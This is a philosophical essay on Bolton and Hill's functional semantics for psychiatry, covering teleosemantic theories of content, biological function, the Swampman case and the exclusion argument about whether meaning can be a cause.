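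Some neuroscientists already do something close to this. They work out which calculations could produce a person's choices, then look for brain areas whose activity varies with the quantities in those calculations. Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, objects that Shea compares explanations that use content only with lists of local causes, and not with other theories that explain goal-directed behaviour without content. Her objection is fair, but it weakens the claim that there must be representations more than it weakens Shea's method for finding out what they represent. A greater limitation for psychiatry is that Shea sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, for which Bolton and Hill most need a theory.

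The account closest to functional semantics may be interactivism. In *The Interactivist Model*, Bickhard also ties representation to action, and he treats a function as a contribution to keeping a system going. His example is a bacterium that swims on when heading towards more sugar and tumbles when heading towards less. On an interactivist account, the bacterium's state is about what it can do next and how that will turn out. If someone replaced the sugar with a chemical that the bacterium could detect but not feed on, it would still swim on, but swimming would do it no good.

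Bolton and Hill explain a state's content by the present condition that would make an action appropriate, whereas interactivists explain it by what the organism anticipates from acting. The difference is small for a bacterium but matters more for an animal that can notice when an action turns out badly, because such an animal can discover its own errors. Bolton and Hill have good reason to add anticipation to their account, because their explanation of delusions depends on how people test their beliefs.

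### Doing without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think all these theories attempt something impossible. Two things may correlate, or one may have evolved to respond to the other, but neither relation is true or false in the way a belief is. They call the task of explaining content in terms of such relations, using only what natural science provides, the Hard Problem of Content. They accept that evolution made simple animals directed at things in their surroundings. But they hold that content, which can be correct or incorrect, appears only in creatures that share public symbols and hold one another to rules for using them. They therefore think that "basic" cognition, which includes much of what people do, has no content.

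Hutto and Myin's best evidence comes from explanations that seem to work without content, such as those of robots that navigate without an inner map. Raleigh is sympathetic to their view, but in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science* he argues that these cases show only that psychologists need not always mention content. In an example he borrows from Dennett, the numerals on a pocket calculator have meaning because people use them in arithmetic, and a technician may find it useful to speak of the part that carries the one. In the same way, the parts of a brain could have content that derives from what whole people do together. Thornton, on his blog In the Space of Reasons (2011), likewise prefers to treat talk of information in brains and bees as convenient shorthand abstracted from human meaning.

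A post on The Brains Blog, *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, calls the whole dispute "merely verbal" and asks whether Hutto and Myin would mind if scientists spoke of "schmepresentations". That criticism is fair for bacteria but less fair for a man who says that the spider in his bath is harmless and then runs away. Hutto and Myin can say that his statement has content, because he makes it in English. But if his fear belongs to basic cognition, they would have to deny that it represents the spider as dangerous. His fear would then not contradict his statement, and Bolton and Hill's explanation of phobias requires that contradiction.

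Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, takes a middle position. He argues that if most of what a creature knows cannot affect a process, as in early vision, we can explain the process as computation without content. We need content to explain a process when anything the creature learns might lead it to revise the result. By this test, explaining ordinary beliefs requires content. The state that keeps the man washing his hands is a harder case, because it persists whatever he learns about how clean they are.

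### The frog

Philosophers have compared these theories using the example of a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. In a simplified version, each of several cells in the frog's eye makes it flick its tongue at a particular place. Usually there is a fly there, and the frog eats it, but the frog also snaps at a dark pellet dangled on a wire. The firing of the cell might mean that there is a fly at that place, or food, or merely something small, dark and moving. Whether the frog is wrong about the pellet depends on which of these the firing means.

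| Theory | What the firing means | Snapping at the pellet |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Not settled, unless the frog can learn new ways to detect the same thing | Not settled |
| Fodor (applying his conditions) | Something small, dark and moving, or a pattern of light on the retina | No error |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving is there | No error |
| Millikan | There is frog food there | Error |
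| Shea | There is something "flyish" there | Error |
| Bickhard (applying interactivism) | Snapping there will lead to eating | Error, which the frog might discover |
| Hutto and Myin | Nothing that could be true or false | A wasted snap |
| Bolton and Hill (inferred) | There is food there | Error |

Fodor's conditions favour small dark things over flies as the content of the frog's state. If every fly turned white, flies would no longer make the frog snap, but other small dark things still would. If small dark things stopped making it snap, flies would stop too. So the law about flies depends on the law about small dark things, and not the reverse. But small dark things make the frog snap only by casting a certain pattern on its retina. If the frog has no other way of detecting them, the same reasoning favours the pattern over small dark things.

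On Neander's theory, the frog is right about the pellet, but it can still make mistakes. Frogs with damage to the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs. Their cells fire at things that are neither small nor dark, which they did not evolve to do.

Fodor used the frog to argue that evolution can't settle whether the frog's internal state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. Suppose that where frogs evolved, all flies were small, dark and moving, and nothing else was. Snapping at flies was then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so one could describe the function either way. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that frogs survived because their prey fed them, not because it was small and dark. This is a good answer about the function of the tongue, but Neander can say just as truly that the eye evolved to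 respond to how things look.

Neander and Millikan agree on the biology but want content to explain different things. Neander's view that a frog's cells represent what its eye can detect suits the question of how the frog picks out its prey, while Millikan's view that they represent food better explains why snapping feeds some frogs and leaves others hungry. Shea imagines a toad that moves to a place full of small dark moving things that are not flies. On Neander's theory, the toad represents these things correctly, yet it goes hungry. She could reply that it sees accurately but has a bad habit. But like Shea, psychiatrists mainly want to explain behaviour that goes badly, and Millikan's theory is better suited to that.

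Bolton and Hill's verdict has to be inferred from their definition. For a frog whose goal is to eat, snapping and swallowing are appropriate when there is food where the tongue lands. The pellet is not food, so the frog makes a mistake when the signal from it produces that response. Snapping at a small dark beetle that nourished the frog would not be a mistake, because the response is as appropriate to a beetle as to a fly.

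An objection to Millikan also applies to Bolton and Hill. Snapping at a fly isn't appropriate if the fly carries a disease or a nearby crow will notice the frog move, so perhaps the firing means that there is healthy food and no crow about. Millikan answers that the frog's eye would have to be sensitive to signs of disease and crows for the firing to mean this, and that the light reaching it contains no such signs. This is sensible, but it makes the content depend on what the eye can detect, which she had seemed to leave out. Bolton and Hill probably need a similar restriction, because the word "appropriate" does not supply one.

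Shea can't choose between "fly" and "flying nutritious object" as the content of the frog's state, so he says "flyish". He doesn't regard this as a defect, because the frog's prey-catching system is too simple to support the distinction. Bergman agrees that the content of some states may really be indeterminate, and compares this with vagueness. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but "bald" is still a useful word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergman's view helps explain why philosophers still disagree about the frog.

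Others find the indeterminacy more damaging. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes it as a leading reason for thinking that attempts to explain content in natural terms will fail. A commenter on The Brains Blog, under *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, says that the only way forward is to make very strong assumptions about which properties a content can involve. Shea makes such an assumption when he relies on causal explanations to favour natural properties over arbitrary combinations such as "fly or pellet". But scientists in other fields rely on the same preference, so the assumption seems reasonable to accept.

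The frog may also be a poor example. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* describes the temptation to say that a frog wants the fly and thinks it can get it by moving its tongue. If we then learn that one simple mechanism links the fly's position to the tongue's direction, we are likely to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" Bolton and Hill could accept this with little loss, provided that people differ from frogs in this respect.

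### Can behaviour settle what someone believes?

People, by contrast, have many beliefs and goals, which raises another problem. As in the umbrella and seedling examples, one belief can lead to different actions. The same action can also fit different beliefs, since someone who takes an umbrella may expect strong sun or want to return it to a friend. If behaviour fixes content, it is not obvious how it could fix the content of any single belief.

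Bolton and Hill reply that we assess beliefs and goals together. Papineau has a more detailed version, based on an idea of Frank Ramsey's called success semantics. It holds, roughly, that a belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. Since people never act on one belief alone, Papineau applies this to sets of beliefs, then compares different sets that share a belief.

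Suppose a hungry woman goes to the kitchen because she believes that there is food in the fridge and that the fridge is in the kitchen. She will succeed if both beliefs are true. Last year she went to the garage instead, because she believed that there was food in the fridge and that the fridge was in the garage. If either pair of beliefs is true, there is food in the fridge, which is the content we want for the belief the pairs share. But the truth of either pair also guarantees something slightly stronger, that there is food in the fridge and the fridge is in the kitchen or the garage. To remove the extra part, we have to consider more pairs, which combine the same belief with beliefs about other places. If the places include everywhere the fridge could be, all the pairs together guarantee only that there is food in the fridge.

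So the comparison can work, but only if we can tell that the same belief occurs in both sets. We can't identify the belief by its content, because the content is what we are trying to find out. If the belief is a physical state of the brain that can recur, we can in principle identify it by that state, which is its vehicle. This is a good reason for Bolton and Hill to keep the encoding thesis, whatever its other difficulties.

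Applying the method also requires knowing what the woman wants. Papineau says that a desire's content is the effect that evolution or learning favoured it for producing. This fits hunger, but it doesn't obviously fit a man's desire to bury his broken phone under a magnolia tree, since nobody's ancestors gained anything by doing that. Papineau could say that the man has combined ideas that got their contents in simpler desires, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Papineau would have to explain this in detail. True beliefs also don't guarantee success, because the fridge door may be jammed and the woman may have no belief about the door.

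Bence Nanay concluded in 2013 that success semantics, as it stood, was open to decisive objections. His abstract in PhilArchive's *References in Teleological theories of mental content* proposes keeping its central idea for the simple mental states that immediately precede an action. This restriction may be too cautious, because a system with many parts can settle contents that none of the parts could settle alone. In Shea's example, monkeys judge the colour of a screen of dots. One brain state might represent that most of the dots are red, or that red covers most of the area. Another might represent that the reward depends on which colour has the most dots, or on which covers the most area. Each reading of the first state fits only one reading of the second, because otherwise the two states together would not explain the monkey's choice. This leaves two possible readings of the whole system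 instead of four. The same should hold for a person's beliefs, which have to fit together across a whole life.

From what the woman who thinks her neighbours are poisoning her eats, her doctor can rule out a wish to starve. But she might act the same way if she believed that the neighbours had cursed her food and that a curse could not pass through a tin. The doctor would have to ask her which she believed. Her answer is also behaviour, so Bolton and Hill can use it. But "poison" is the right word for poison because of how English speakers use it, and the regulation of her eating does not determine that use.

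## Whether natural functions can supply standards of correctness

Bolton and Hill can call a deer mistaken when it runs from a shadow only because its warning system is supposed to get it away from predators. If nothing in nature is supposed to do anything, the deer's alarm is neither right nor wrong. Functional semantics therefore needs natural functions that a state or an organ can fail to perform.

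### Two theories of what a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise that doctors find useful, but nobody thinks that hearts are for making the noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists what philosophers usually want from a theory of function. Functions should explain something, they should differ from lucky benefits such as a nose's ability to hold up glasses, and things should be able to malfunction.

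In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windscreen wipers, which are on a car because they can remove water. Wright meant his definition to cover both wipers and hearts, but it covers too much. Christopher Boorse described a scientist who notices a leak in a gas hose and passes out from the gas before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, so Wright's definition wrongly counts releasing gas as its function.

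Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid such cases by tying natural functions to copying and natural selection. On their view, a heart's function is whatever earlier hearts did that helped hearts of that kind to spread, which was pumping rather than thumping. A thing can have a selected function that it hardly ever performs. Few sperm fertilise an egg, but that is still their function, because sperm exist today only as a result of the few that did.

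A heart that stops pumping still descends from hearts that spread because they pumped, so it is failing to perform its function. Paul Sheldon Davies objects that the theory can't allow for defective hearts. If an organ counts as a heart only because it does what hearts were selected to do, then an organ that can't pump isn't a heart at all, and so can't be a defective one. Ema Sullivan-Bissett answers that we also classify organs by their structure. This seems right, since a pathologist can recognise a heart that has permanently stopped beating.

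Another objection is that William Harvey knew what hearts were for in 1616, long before Darwin. Millikan replies that she is offering a theory of what functions are, not a definition of the word. A harder problem is deciding which part of a trait's history determines its function. Feathers may have spread at first because they attracted mates, and later because they kept animals warm or helped them fly. Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests that only fairly recent selection matters, though critics doubt that anyone can say how recent.

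In 1975, Robert Cummins defined a part's function without reference to its history, as what the part contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. He wanted to know how a body delivers oxygen to its tissues, rather than why animals have hearts. This systemic-capacity function is easier to study, because one can examine a heart without knowing anything about its ancestors. But a heart with a hole in the wall between its chambers may pump too little blood to keep someone alive. On Cummins's theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a heart "simply lacks that function". Cummins accepts the implication that the heart has not failed at anything.

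Cummins's theory also assigns functions very freely. Eavy imagines a surgeon who unknowingly drops a contact lens into a patient's chest. The lens drifts into a wound in the heart and seals it, and the patient recovers. On Cummins's theory, the lens now has the function of sealing the heart. The heart's thumping noise also has a function if someone wants to explain how a body makes sounds. Cummins says that talk of functions becomes strained when it explains so little. Eavy concludes that the purposes come from whoever chose which capacity to study. That goes too far, because the heart would contribute to circulation even if nobody had ever studied circulation. But a cancer also contributes to a person's death, and nothing in Cummins's theory makes circulation, rather than death, the standard for whether a body is working correctly.

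### What Bolton and Hill need

Bolton and Hill can explain how the body keeps its blood pressure steady using only Cummins's functions, by describing what the baroreceptors, nerves and heart each contribute. But, as den Boer notes, they also think that explaining a breakdown requires mentioning the circuit's rules. Cummins's functions are not enough for this, because on his theory a circuit that lets the pressure fall merely has different capacities from one that keeps it steady.

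The comparison with an aeroplane is meant to provide the missing standard. If a rudder jams on an aeroplane's first flight, it has never steered anything, but it was supposed to, because the engineers put it there for steering.

Organisms have no builders, so Bolton and Hill turn to evolution. They say that the anxiety system "was selected in evolution" to detect danger. This is a claim about selected function, like Papineau's in *Teleosemantics*. To explain a particular person's beliefs, Bolton and Hill also need that person's own goals. Evolution may explain why the woman who fears poison wants to stay alive, but it doesn't explain why she wants her sister to visit on Sunday.

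### Eavy's charge of circularity

Eavy argues that the appeal to evolution fails because it assumes what it is supposed to explain. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. A brain state has content only if it can be mistaken, and it can be mistaken only if there is a norm that it can fail to meet.
2. Such a norm requires a purpose, since a thing goes wrong only in relation to what it is for.
3. Bolton and Hill get the purposes of brain states from natural selection.
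4. Natural selection is a causal process. It anticipates nothing and aims at nothing, so it has no purposes to give.
5. Talk of what evolution selected or designed a system "for" therefore makes sense only if it borrows the meaning these words have when people select or design things.
6. People who select or design things have goals in mind, and having a goal in mind is a case of intentionality.
7. So the theory assumes the intentionality that it set out to explain.

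Eavy illustrates the fourth premise with seashells. Suppose that for a hundred years the tide has washed only shells lighter than 50 grams onto a certain beach. If a heavier shell turns up one morning, something unusual has happened, but the sea hasn't made a mistake. Someone collecting red shells who picks up a brown one has made a mistake, because she was looking for red ones. Eavy thinks evolution is like the tide, in that we can learn from it what usually happens but not what ought to happen.

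The tide sorts shells, but the shells on the beach don't produce more shells like themselves. Evolution differs because hearts that pumped well kept animals alive long enough to have young with similar hearts. Pumping therefore helps to explain why there are hearts today, and this explanation doesn't require a selector. If "purpose" means a result that somebody anticipates, the second premise is doubtful, because a heart can fail to do what hearts exist to do even though nobody anticipated the result. If it means only an effect that explains why a thing exists, the fourth premise is false.

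Eavy would say that this changes the meaning of "purpose". He compares the step from what hearts have done to what they ought to do with Hume's step from "is" to "ought", which Hume thought needed a justification. He has a point, since nobody blames a failing heart. But functional semantics doesn't need this further "ought". It needs some fact to settle which condition the deer's alarm is about, and one such fact is that running helped earlier deer when a predator was nearby. Whether a predator is nearby this evening is a separate fact, and if there isn't one, the alarm is false.

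This reply works better for deer than for people. The woman who fears poison ought to change her mind when her sister eats the soup and stays well. That "ought" concerns evidence and reasons, and it is hard to see how facts about what helped her ancestors could fully account for it.

For cases like hers, Bolton and Hill can reply that they never promised to reduce meaning to anything else. Some circular explanations are harmless for a non-reductionist. Lenders and borrowers can't be explained without mentioning each other, but someone who learns how they are related has learned something about loans. Similarly, explaining the woman's beliefs partly by her goals can be informative, even if explaining her goals means mentioning her beliefs.

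So Eavy's argument doesn't affect Bolton and Hill's definition of content. But it does threaten their claim that intentionality is a real feature of hearts and genes, which Bolton and Gillett later used to argue that the natural world has a place for meaning. If hearts had purposes only because biologists describe them in words borrowed from human planning, hearts would be no evidence for that conclusion. To defend their claim, Bolton and Hill have to say that pumping explains why hearts exist, whatever words biologists use, and not just that the circle is harmless.

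The aeroplane comparison doesn't help them do that, because engineers plan ahead. Philip Kitcher credits Darwin with the discovery that we can think of design without a designer. Eavy replies that "design" then either means a mere pattern, like the symmetry of a fern leaf, or implies a designer after all. Bolton and Hill could avoid this dispute by dropping the word. The aeroplane comparison would still explain only how a part can have a function it has never performed, and not how it gets that function when nobody assigns it.

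Biologists seem to find the idea of a mistake useful. In *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function*, Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2024) argue that mistakes by organisms are a unifying theme in biology and that studying them is experimentally productive, though they acknowledge that their theory must contend with the debate about functions. This is some reason to take natural mistakes seriously, although the idea could be useful even if it is borrowed from outside biology.

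### Selected, and selected for

Even if natural selection gives traits their functions, we still have to work out which functions it gave them. Elliott Sober explained the problem with a child's toy, a box whose lid has holes of different shapes. If all the balls that fit through the round hole happen to be green, the lid has selected green balls. But it selected them for being round, since a red ball of the same size would also have gone through.

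Thornton argues in *Naturalism and dysfunction* that the past alone can't tell us what a trait was selected for. He takes the argument from Wittgenstein, who pointed out that any finite set of examples fits many different rules. Deer have survived by running away from tigers, but everything they have done so far also fits the rule "run away from tigers until the year 2100, and towards them after that". If this second rule were the alarm's function, a deer that ran at a tiger in 2101 would be responding correctly. Philosophers call such rules "bent". They pose a bigger problem than whether the frog is responding to flies or to small dark things, because a bent function could require completely different behaviour in the future.

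Millikan discusses the problem using male hoverflies, which catch females in mid-air. A male turns through an angle that depends on how fast the female's image is moving across his eye. His ancestors' flights also fit countless more complicated rules. But Millikan says that a complication is not part of the function if we can explain equally well without it why those ancestors found mates.

Thornton asks what makes Millikan's explanation the simpler one. Some rules strike us as simple because we already think in certain ways. Millikan is trying to explain how anyone comes to have thoughts with particular contents, so she can't rely on our sense of which contents are natural.

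This seems to prove too much as an objection to selected functions in general. Physicists too have to prefer "unsupported stones fall" to "unsupported stones fall until 2100", and nobody concludes from this that gravity is indeterminate. People can also rely on an ability while explaining it, as scientists do when they use their eyes to study vision.

Thornton's argument has more force against Millikan's hope of explaining in biological terms even what makes one thought follow logically from another. On Thornton's reading, Fodor mostly takes such connections for granted and asks how a physical creature could follow them. Bolton and Hill reject Fodor's theory of content, but they also take it for granted that some responses make sense in light of others. The objection therefore largely fails to apply to them, unless they rely on evolution alone to settle what a state is about. Thornton's main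 target is Jerome Wakefield's definition of mental disorder, which relies on selected functions. Thornton prefers a naturalism like John McDowell's, which treats norms as part of nature without reducing them to anything physical. Bolton and Hill could similarly treat norms as part of biology without such a reduction.

### Functions that begin within a lifetime

Many of the mental states that matter to psychiatrists, such as a fear of eviction letters or of the squeal of a bus's brakes, are too new for natural selection to have shaped them individually. The same is true of the antibodies that the immune system makes against viruses no earlier animal has met.

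Millikan says that new items, such as antibodies, derive their functions from the systems that produce them. The immune system has the function of producing whatever will fight an invader, so a new antibody has the function of fighting the new virus. Justin Garson appeals instead to a process like selection within a single body, which keeps some structures and loses others because of what they do. Either approach would suit Bolton and Hill's account of learned rules. The girl who hid her tears from her father kept doing so because it prevented his anger, so hiding them has that function even though natural selection did not produce this particular habit.

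Learning can confer functions that a patient would be better off without. If a compulsive hand-washer learned his habit because washing brought relief, then his washing performs its learned function by relieving him. To say that anything has gone wrong, one has to appeal to the evolved function of the fear behind the habit, or to what the man himself wants.

### Standards without a history

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, look for norms in how a living thing is organised. A heart keeps the body going by pumping blood, and the body keeps the heart going because some of that blood carries oxygen to the heart's muscle. On this account, a part has a function if it helps maintain a complex organisation that helps maintain the part. The standard comes from what the system must do to continue existing. A candle flame also maintains itself,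 by melting the wax that feeds it, but it lacks the complex organisation the account requires because it has no organised set of parts with different jobs.

This explains the blood pressure example better than Cummins's theory does. In 1943 Norbert Wiener and colleagues proposed that behaviour has a goal if negative feedback controls it, meaning that the system reduces its departures from some level. By that test, a baroreceptor circuit that has reset to a higher pressure has a new goal and achieves it. An organisational account can add that the higher pressure damages the arteries on which the whole body, including the circuit, depends.

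The account has trouble with reproduction, because a mother's milk maintains her child's body rather than her own. Its defenders can treat parent and child as stages of one larger system that lasts for generations. But Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue that functions then depend on what earlier generations did, as they do for Wright, so the account is historical after all.

Self-maintenance is also too narrow a standard for much of what people do. A firefighter who runs into a burning house to save a child acts in line with her goal, though she would be safer outside. Bolton and Hill could use the organisational account for hearts and hormones, but they could not use it to determine which of the firefighter's beliefs were correct.

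### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, goes to Davidson's home and appears to write philosophy.

Swampman's heart beats like anyone else's, but it has no function on the theory of selected functions, because its existence is not a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. If it stopped, he would die, but it would not have failed to perform a function. His brain states would have no functions either, so a theory that bases content on selected functions implies that he has no beliefs. Davidson also held that Swampman would have no thoughts, but his reason was that Swampman had never encountered the people and things his words seem to be about. Swampman's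 heart would have a function from its first beat on Cummins's theory, and also on the organisational account if his present organisation is enough.

Suppose the lightning copies the woman who fears poison. The copy pushes away her soup, opens a tin and shuts the windows. It would be strange for a doctor to say that she isn't afraid of anything. It would be less strange to say that she doesn't remember her sister, since the copy has never met the sister. History does seem to help determine whom a thought is about, but it is harder to believe that it helps determine whether someone is frightened.

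Defenders of selected functions can answer that lightning never creates such a copy, and that a theory of real hearts and fears need not cover imaginary ones. Shea can weaken the objection further, because on his theory survival and learning also confer functions. The copy would have no functions in the first instant, but would begin to acquire them as she ate, avoided harm and learned from the results.

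Bolton and Hill face the full objection only if they base every function on evolution. Their definition of content refers to what a system is trying to achieve, and the copy seems to be trying to stay alive. If her present behaviour is enough for her to have that goal, her fear has content from the start. They would then have to explain what makes something a goal without appealing to its history, and Wiener's feedback test is too weak, because a thermostat passes it.

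### Which standard applies?

Bolton and Hill's more serious problem may be that they have too many standards of correctness, and these can conflict. Suppose a man crosses the road whenever he sees a dog. His alarm evolved to detect danger, and the dogs he sees are on leads, so by that standard his alarm is mistaken. But he learned to cross because crossing calms him, and it does calm him, so by that standard crossing succeeds. He also wants to visit his sister, who keeps two terriers, and avoiding dogs badly hinders that. If the standard is survival, crossing makes almost no difference.

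Each of these standards could determine what counts as "appropriate" in Bolton and Hill's definition, and Bolton and Hill don't say which takes priority when the standards conflict. The evolved function gives the most plausible account of what his alarm is about, because it explains why the alarm makes him avoid things at all. His own goals better explain why he might want help. Bolton and Hill can use both standards, but they can then no longer write as if a system had a single normal function that determined both what its states mean and whether the person is doing well.

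## Whether meaning itself is a cause

The woman who thinks her neighbours are poisoning her pushes away a bowl of soup. Nerve impulses travel down her arm and her muscles contract. A physiologist could in principle trace those impulses back to her brain without mentioning poison. Bolton and Hill say that the meaning of her belief also makes her push the bowl. But if the firing in her brain is enough to move her arm, it is hard to see what the meaning adds.

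### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim did most to turn this worry into an argument, which philosophers call the exclusion argument. Applied to the soup, it goes as follows:

1. What the woman's belief means is not the same thing as any physical property of her brain.
2. The movement of her arm has a physical cause that is enough by itself to produce it.
3. An effect does not have two separate causes, each enough by itself, except by coincidence, as when two assassins' bullets hit a man at the same moment.
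4. The soup is not a coincidence of that kind, since people act on their beliefs all day long.
5. So the physical properties of her brain state move her arm, and its meaning does not.

Bolton and Hill accept the first premise, because they deny that meaning reduces to anything physical. They also don't want to reject the second, because nerve impulses would then have to break the laws of physics whenever somebody had a thought. If the rest of the argument works, the meaning of her belief is epiphenomenal, that is, it accompanies the causes of her behaviour but has no effects. T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which does nothing to drive the engine.

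One response is that the argument proves too much, because the same reasoning implies that what a baroreceptor's firing is about, namely blood pressure, has no effect on the heart rate. Bolton and Hill explain the heart and the woman in the same way, so they could say that an argument that denies a causal role to so much of what physiology describes must contain a mistake. But a critic can accept the conclusion in both cases and say that the muscle does the pumping, while its function is a fact about where it came from. Swampman's heart would pump exactly as well as Davidson's, although it has no history and so, on one theory, no function.

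### Davidson's difficulty

Davidson's own view, that strict physical laws cover all causation, seems to lead straight to this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, he thought the laws must be physical because no other science could complete a set of strict laws without bringing in factors from outside it. On his view, the woman's thought about poison can move her arm because it is also a physical event.

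That makes the thought a cause without showing that it causes anything because of what it means. Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would still break if they meant something else or nothing.

In 1997 Thornton argued that Bolton and Hill inherit Davidson's difficulty. In the same year Bolton published "Encoding of Meaning", which, according to its subtitle, deconstructs the distinction between meaning and causality. The encoding thesis makes it easy to see how a belief could move an arm, since brain states can cause movement. But a critic could reply that the code moves the arm by its voltage and chemistry rather than its meaning, just as the soprano's voice breaks the glass by its pitch and loudness.

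Raymont (1999), in *An Idle Threat*, rejects the charge that views like Davidson's make the mind epiphenomenal. If each mental event is a physical event, and physical events are causes, then mental events are causes too. Davidson went further and denied that it makes sense to ask which of an event's properties did the causing. On his view, one event causes another however we describe them, just as a woman is taller than her brother whether we call her the dentist or the eldest child. But people ask about properties all the time, and it makes sense for an engineer to ask whether a bridge fell because of a lorry's weight or its colour.

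Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, argues that Davidson's view is stable only if he sticks to this reply, but that it then can't explain how reasons and actions are connected. Hutto doesn't think reducing reasons to something else would help, because that would lose what is special about explaining an action by a reason. He concludes that philosophers should give up the idea that reasons are causes. At the end he also considers changing our understanding of causation so that the problem never arises. Bolton and Hill had already done this the year before Thornton's criticism.

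Lalumera, in *Reasons and causes in psychiatry*, thinks that Davidson's 1963 account is still a valid option for psychiatrists. She points out that they already combine many kinds of factors in their explanations, and that researchers test interpersonal psychotherapy as they would any other treatment. In practice, then, psychiatrists and researchers no longer keep reasons and causes apart. This is a good reason to want a theory that justifies what they do, but it doesn't provide one, because people can treat something as a cause for years and be mistaken.

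### Two senses of "information"

Bolton and Hill use information to connect meaning with the brain. Banner and Thornton complain that they shift between two senses of the word, and this shift threatens the connection. Information in the first sense is what neurons transmit, which looks like an ordinary part of nature. But only information in the second sense, what a person believes or fears, would be the meaning that Bolton and Hill set out to explain.

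Presumably context turns the first into the second, since the firing occurs in the brain of someone who lives among neighbours, soup and tap water. Banner and Thornton accept this but argue that if the firing is about poison only because of the person's life and surroundings, then the firing pattern by itself isn't information in the second sense, and it becomes unclear what the brain is supposed to encode.

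Bolton and Hill can agree with much of this. They say that the same cause can mean different things to different systems, and on the modest reading of the encoding thesis, only the vehicle is in the brain. But that reading makes the exclusion argument harder to answer. The woman and her double on another planet have matching brains and move their arms in the same way, but their beliefs differ in content because they are about different neighbours. If meaning can differ while every movement of the arm stays the same, meaning does not seem to affect the arm.

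Brendan Lalor's 1997 paper *It Is What You Think* rejects the assumption behind this worry, that a state's causal powers must depend only on the microscopic structure inside the head. It also denies that we should worry merely because a state could have had the same effects without its meaning. One way to support the first point is to describe the effects more fully. The woman shuts her windows against the couple downstairs, while her double shuts hers against a different couple on a different planet. Those are different actions even if the two women's arms move in the same way. This reply is reasonable, although a follower of Kim will say that physical causes only have to produce the arm movements, and that the couple downstairs are only part of how someone describes what happened.

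Some philosophers doubt that even neuroscientists need to mention content. According to *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, Frances Egan holds that neuroscientists identify a representation by the mathematical function the system computes, and ascribe content to it only when doing so is helpful. The paper responds with Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition, which recorded from about two hundred macaque brain cells and reconstructed the faces the monkeys were looking at. It argues that Chang and Tsao had to identify the states by what they represented, and that natural relations between cells and faces determined what they represented. This is good evidence that content in the first of Banner and Thornton's senses has a use in science. Bolton and Hill, however, hold that content also depends on what the monkey then does about the face, and an experimenter can reconstruct a face from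 the cells' activity without knowing that.

### Thornton's second reading

In *Re/Mis-reading Bolton and Hill*, Thornton explains that he changed his mind about how to read the book. He had first taken the encoding thesis as the foundation for its claims about intentional causality. On that reading, Bolton and Hill look like what John McDowell calls "bald naturalists", who try to find a place for the mind in a world they describe without mentioning meaning. They deny this, and Thornton wondered whether it would be better to ignore the encoding thesis altogether. The main claim would then be that intentional causality occurs throughout living nature, and that human reasons are one example among many.

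This reading avoids the argument about codes and voltages. But on Thornton's first reading, the encoding thesis served to connect the thin information in a bee's dance with the full meaning of a human thought. Without it, bees and people must have information in the same sense. Thornton says the result would be a world full of meaning, "more McDowellian than McDowell", and calls it panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere. He adds that Bolton and Hill obviously wouldn't intend this.

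"Panpsychism" is too strong a word for Bolton and Hill's view, because they find intentional causality only where there are norms of function, which stones and planets lack, and they never say that a blood vessel is conscious. But Thornton has found a gap in their theory. A bee can't be asked which flowers it means, and it doesn't change its dance because another bee has pointed out a contradiction. If the bee's dance and the woman's belief are causes of the same kind, Bolton and Hill still have to explain how a cause that responds to argument differs from one that doesn't.

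Fulford had made a related complaint in his review for Times Higher Education. Bolton and Hill set out to reconcile reasons with causes, he wrote, but "We have ended up assimilating reasons to causes." He accepted that science can explain a good deal of human behaviour, but he doubted that everything we need to understand about people can be understood in this way.

### What only meaning predicts

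Bolton and Hill's own argument starts from the claim that nobody can predict goal-directed behaviour without referring to information. The woman's doctor can predict what she will refuse to eat because he knows what she believes. Somebody with perfect knowledge of her brain and her kitchen might predict every movement she makes, but the list of movements wouldn't show that she was avoiding poison.

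A critic can accept all this and still object that the belief could predict what the woman's brain is about to do without causing it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. So Bolton and Hill need to show that the pattern the doctor has noticed is causal.

Stephen Yablo describes a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and is shown a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would also have pecked at a crimson triangle and would have ignored a green one. "Red" is therefore a better answer than "scarlet" to the question of what made the difference, because it leaves out a detail that didn't matter. Red and scarlet are not competing causes, as two bullets might be. If meaning is related to firing in something like this way, the third premise of the exclusion argument doesn't apply to it.

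### Changing what something means

Interventionists, most famously James Woodward, build a theory of causation on this idea. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention that changed X would change Y, provided the intervention affects Y only through X. Forcing a barometer's needle down doesn't change the weather, so the needle doesn't cause storms.

Suppose, to simplify greatly, that the woman's brain could be in any of four states when the soup arrives. In states A and B she believes the soup is poisoned and pushes the bowl away. In C and D she believes it is wholesome and eats it. She is in fact in state A. An intervention that moved her from A to B would change her brain but not what she does, while one that moved her from A to C would change her belief, and she would eat. Her action depends on whether she is in one of the first two states or one of the last two, which is exactly the difference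 between the two beliefs. So the meaning qualifies as a cause, and it explains why she pushed the bowl away better than the particular firing pattern does.

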